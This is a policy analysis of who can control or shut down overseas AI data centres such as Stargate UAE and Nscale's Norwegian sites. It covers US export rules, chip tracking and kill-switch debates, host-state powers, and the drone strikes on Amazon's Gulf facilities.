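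A ban on spare parts would work slowly. If every unexpected interruption in Meta's Llama 3 cluster had permanently destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 18% of its chips in a year. That is a rough upper limit, because the assumption is far too pessimistic. A failed switch or cooling pump could disable a whole rack, but engineers could take parts from broken machines. Installed software would mostly keep working without updates, although security holes would stay open.

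Export rules also restrict what Americans do for foreign customers. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) describes a policy on training AI models for companies headquartered in China. Americans may need a licence to help if they know the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This policy is too narrow to affect Microsoft's work in Norway, but BIS could write a broader restriction on support.

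An order to the tenant would be much faster than any of this. In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. A similar letter to OpenAI could end its service in Abu Dhabi even if the chips, power and cooling still worked. G42 could load a freely available model onto any chips it owned, but it could not replace OpenAI's latest model.

### Can anyone disable a chip remotely?

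Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that its GPUs contain any hidden means of disabling them and argues that they never should contain one, because hackers could find a kill switch too and customers would stop trusting American chips. The company compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government that researchers found to have fundamental flaws.

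Nvidia has a commercial interest in that answer, but no public evidence contradicts it. Nvidia's data-centre chips accept only firmware (their built-in control software) that Nvidia has signed, so the company could in principle disable them less directly, by writing an update that the operator would still have to install. A provider that feared such an order could refuse updates and accept the security risk.

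Efforts to track chips are much further along than efforts to disable them. According to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026), Nvidia now requires neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are. This presumably covers Nscale and Core42. If so, Nscale, a British company, has to prove to Nvidia where its chips in Norway are, even though those chips needed no American licence. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive described the software as a way to detect and prevent smuggling.

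Congress may require location checks by law. In July, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills due to be added to the Senate's defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), but they were not yet law.

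*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March 2026 committee version of the bill, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Periodic on-site audits would count, so the department could choose them over tracking software. Rehman objects that an operator could hide evidence before an inspection it knew was coming. The requirement applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it apparently wouldn't cover chips already in Narvik unless they were transferred.

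The chip industry's trade body says the bill's requirements may not be feasible. Rep. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

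Supporters of tracking chips say it would not lead to disabling them. The location software proposed by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, could not slow or stop a chip, even after someone moved it. But a manufacturer could also build a chip that stopped working when it failed a location check, and European buyers have no say in whether Congress later asks for one.

### What could the host state do?

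The host country can cut off a data centre's electricity, and the Emirati authorities have already done so. When an Amazon site in the UAE caught fire in March 2026, the fire department cut both the mains supply and the generators. Amazon then had to wait for permission to restore power, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The fire department acted for safety, but a shutdown meant to put pressure on Amazon would have had the same effect on customers.

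Power rationing could become a problem in Abu Dhabi. At full capacity, the planned campus could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The first 200 megawatts would be about 1% of current demand and much easier to keep running through a shortage. In Norway, the energy regulator, NVE, is also the rationing authority and can order compulsory cuts. A site that generates its own power, as Nscale plans to do in West Virginia, is less exposed to grid rationing but needs a steady supply of gas.

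Governments can also take over the site. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers make emergency regulations to requisition property, with or without compensation. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Norway also has requisition powers, and its Security Act lets the cabinet stop activities that threaten national security. The cabinet used the Act in 2021 to block the sale of the engine maker Bergen Engines to a Russian-controlled company. It might also be able to use the Act to bar a tenant, though doing so to Microsoft would be a far bigger step.

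A host government that seized a data centre would not gain the tenant's AI service, because the tenant could delete its models remotely or withhold the encryption keys. To use the thousands of chips inside, officials would need their own engineers, software and model, which could take weeks to arrange.

The UAE has an advantage because its government agencies, including the armed forces, are themselves on the American exemption list. If they took over chips that G42 had imported under the exemption, the transfer would not in itself need an American licence. The conditions on G42's earlier chips might still forbid a transfer.

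### Could the tenant move its work?

A tenant would need under three minutes to copy the weights of a trillion-parameter model over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. Moving the computing is much harder, because the tenant needs spare chips somewhere else. The first phase of Stargate UAE should hold 70,000 to 100,000 chips, and few companies keep that many idle.

OpenAI could relocate the answering of users' requests more easily than a training run, because it could spread the requests over several sites and accept slower service. A training run would have to stop until a single large cluster became available, though it could restart from its last saved state.

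If a local data centre fails, local customers might not be able to move their computing abroad. A ministry that requires its data to stay in the country, for example, can't use a backup in Ireland. The location rule that makes a service "sovereign" also limits its choice of backup sites.

### The attacks on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, soon after the war with Iran began, Amazon reported that "objects" had struck one of its UAE data centres and started a fire. The next day it said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to the statement in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that the attacks damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and that water from the firefighting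 caused further damage.

Cloud companies divide each region into several "availability zones", groups of buildings far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one. The strikes disrupted two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region. Standard backup arrangements failed because several sites were physically damaged at once, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026). Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed, according to Just Security. Amazon's services in the area were still disrupted in September.

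Iran then threatened the companies behind Stargate UAE, and later the campus itself. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026) that in March Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared the regional operations of 18 American technology companies "legitimate targets". The list included Oracle and Cisco, which are partners in the project, and Microsoft, a shareholder in G42. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the campus and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight".

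The map was apparently accurate. According to The Straits Times, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war. There is no public report of a strike on the campus.

### Is the UAE redesigning the campus?

Reuters reported on 11 September that the UAE was revising the project. Its six unnamed sources included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering adding air defences, building halls underground and putting the most sensitive systems, such as military ones, inside mountains. Other likely measures included blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

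None of this is confirmed. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to being final or how it would affect costs and timing. G42 neither confirmed nor denied a redesign, replying that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details.

Khazna announced in December that it had finished the first two buildings. This fits the report, because two of the sources had said the first phase would continue with some added protection. But it is little evidence for or against dispersal, which concerns the later phases. Telecompaper reports that Khazna is mobilising for the next phase but does not say where it will be. Khazna's separate data centre in Ajman is not evidence of dispersal either, since the company announced it in 2024, before the war. A building contract for a second Stargate UAE site, or satellite images of one, would be much better evidence.

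Spreading the computing across several sites would limit the damage from any one strike, though this works better for answering users' questions than for a large training run. The mountains would offer cover, but the northern ones are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is.

War also makes the computing more expensive. Just Security's model assumes a six-month delay, construction costs that are 10% higher (excluding computing equipment), and war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost each year. Under those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. Insurance for the $30 billion first phase would cost $150 million a year.

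### Are Norway and Britain safer hosts?

Norway and Britain belong to NATO, whose members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The UAE is an American "Major Defense Partner", a status for military cooperation that includes no such promise. The NATO promise should deter an open missile attack on Narvik or Loughton, but it could not stop the missiles if deterrence failed, and each ally decides for itself what help to send.

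Military bases can protect the area around them but also attract attacks, in Europe as in the Gulf. Evenes air station, where Norway keeps F-35 fighters on alert, is roughly 30 kilometres from Narvik. It would be an obvious target in a war with Russia, and the nearby power lines and railway might be targets too.

Sabotage is a more likely danger in peacetime, because an attacker can deny it and allies may disagree about how to respond. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, releasing water for four hours. Nobody was hurt. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. Nscale's Norwegian sites depend on hydroelectric power, so an attacker could cut them off without access to the chips.

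### What do European governments fear from Washington?

The alliance does not protect Norway and Britain from US pressure. In January 2026 President Trump threatened both countries and six other European allies with tariffs over Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days. Washington also used the suspension of its technology agreement with Britain to seek concessions on other issues.

European officials also worry about American services. After the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in February 2025, he lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court as a whole. The case did not involve AI chips, but it showed that an American decision could affect an individual official in The Hague through his software supplier.

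For data centres, the most realistic fear is that the US will gradually restrict access to chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given Norway easier access than Portugal, and Portugal had no say in it. A future US administration could favour some allies in the same way or attach conditions to the next generation of chips. There is no public case of the US government cutting off an ally's installed AI chips, and doing so would make other countries warier of buying American technology.

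### Does mutual dependence restrain Washington?

The case for restraint is that a cut-off would hurt Americans too. Microsoft would lose capacity it had contracted for, Nvidia would lose sales, and other countries would have a reason to try Huawei. Abu Dhabi could also halt the matching investments it has promised in American data centres.

But OpenAI could absorb the loss of Stargate UAE far more easily than Abu Dhabi could find another supplier of frontier chips and models. Even if completed, the site would use only 3% to 5% of the power that Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need by late 2027. The UAE's existing investments in American data centres also give it little leverage, because the buildings are in the United States, where the government could freeze the UAE's assets.

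Just Security points out that the Gulf states had to deal with the consequences of a war that the United States had helped to start. Some observers had speculated that Gulf investment in American AI would instead secure Washington's support for the region's defence. The presence of American companies did not deter Iran, and it gave Iran more American targets.

Just Security's objection that the July exemption gave away American control is only partly right. BIS can withdraw the exemption, but it cannot easily recover chips already delivered, so each delivery shifts some power to the host. That power returns to the United States as the chips age, because Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year and a host without new supplies would fall steadily behind.

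Mutual dependence probably makes the US government reluctant to cut off a friendly host, but it does not give the host equal power. The Emirati or Norwegian government could shut down a site on its own territory today, while the US government could bar OpenAI or Microsoft from using that site and decide whether the site ever received better chips.
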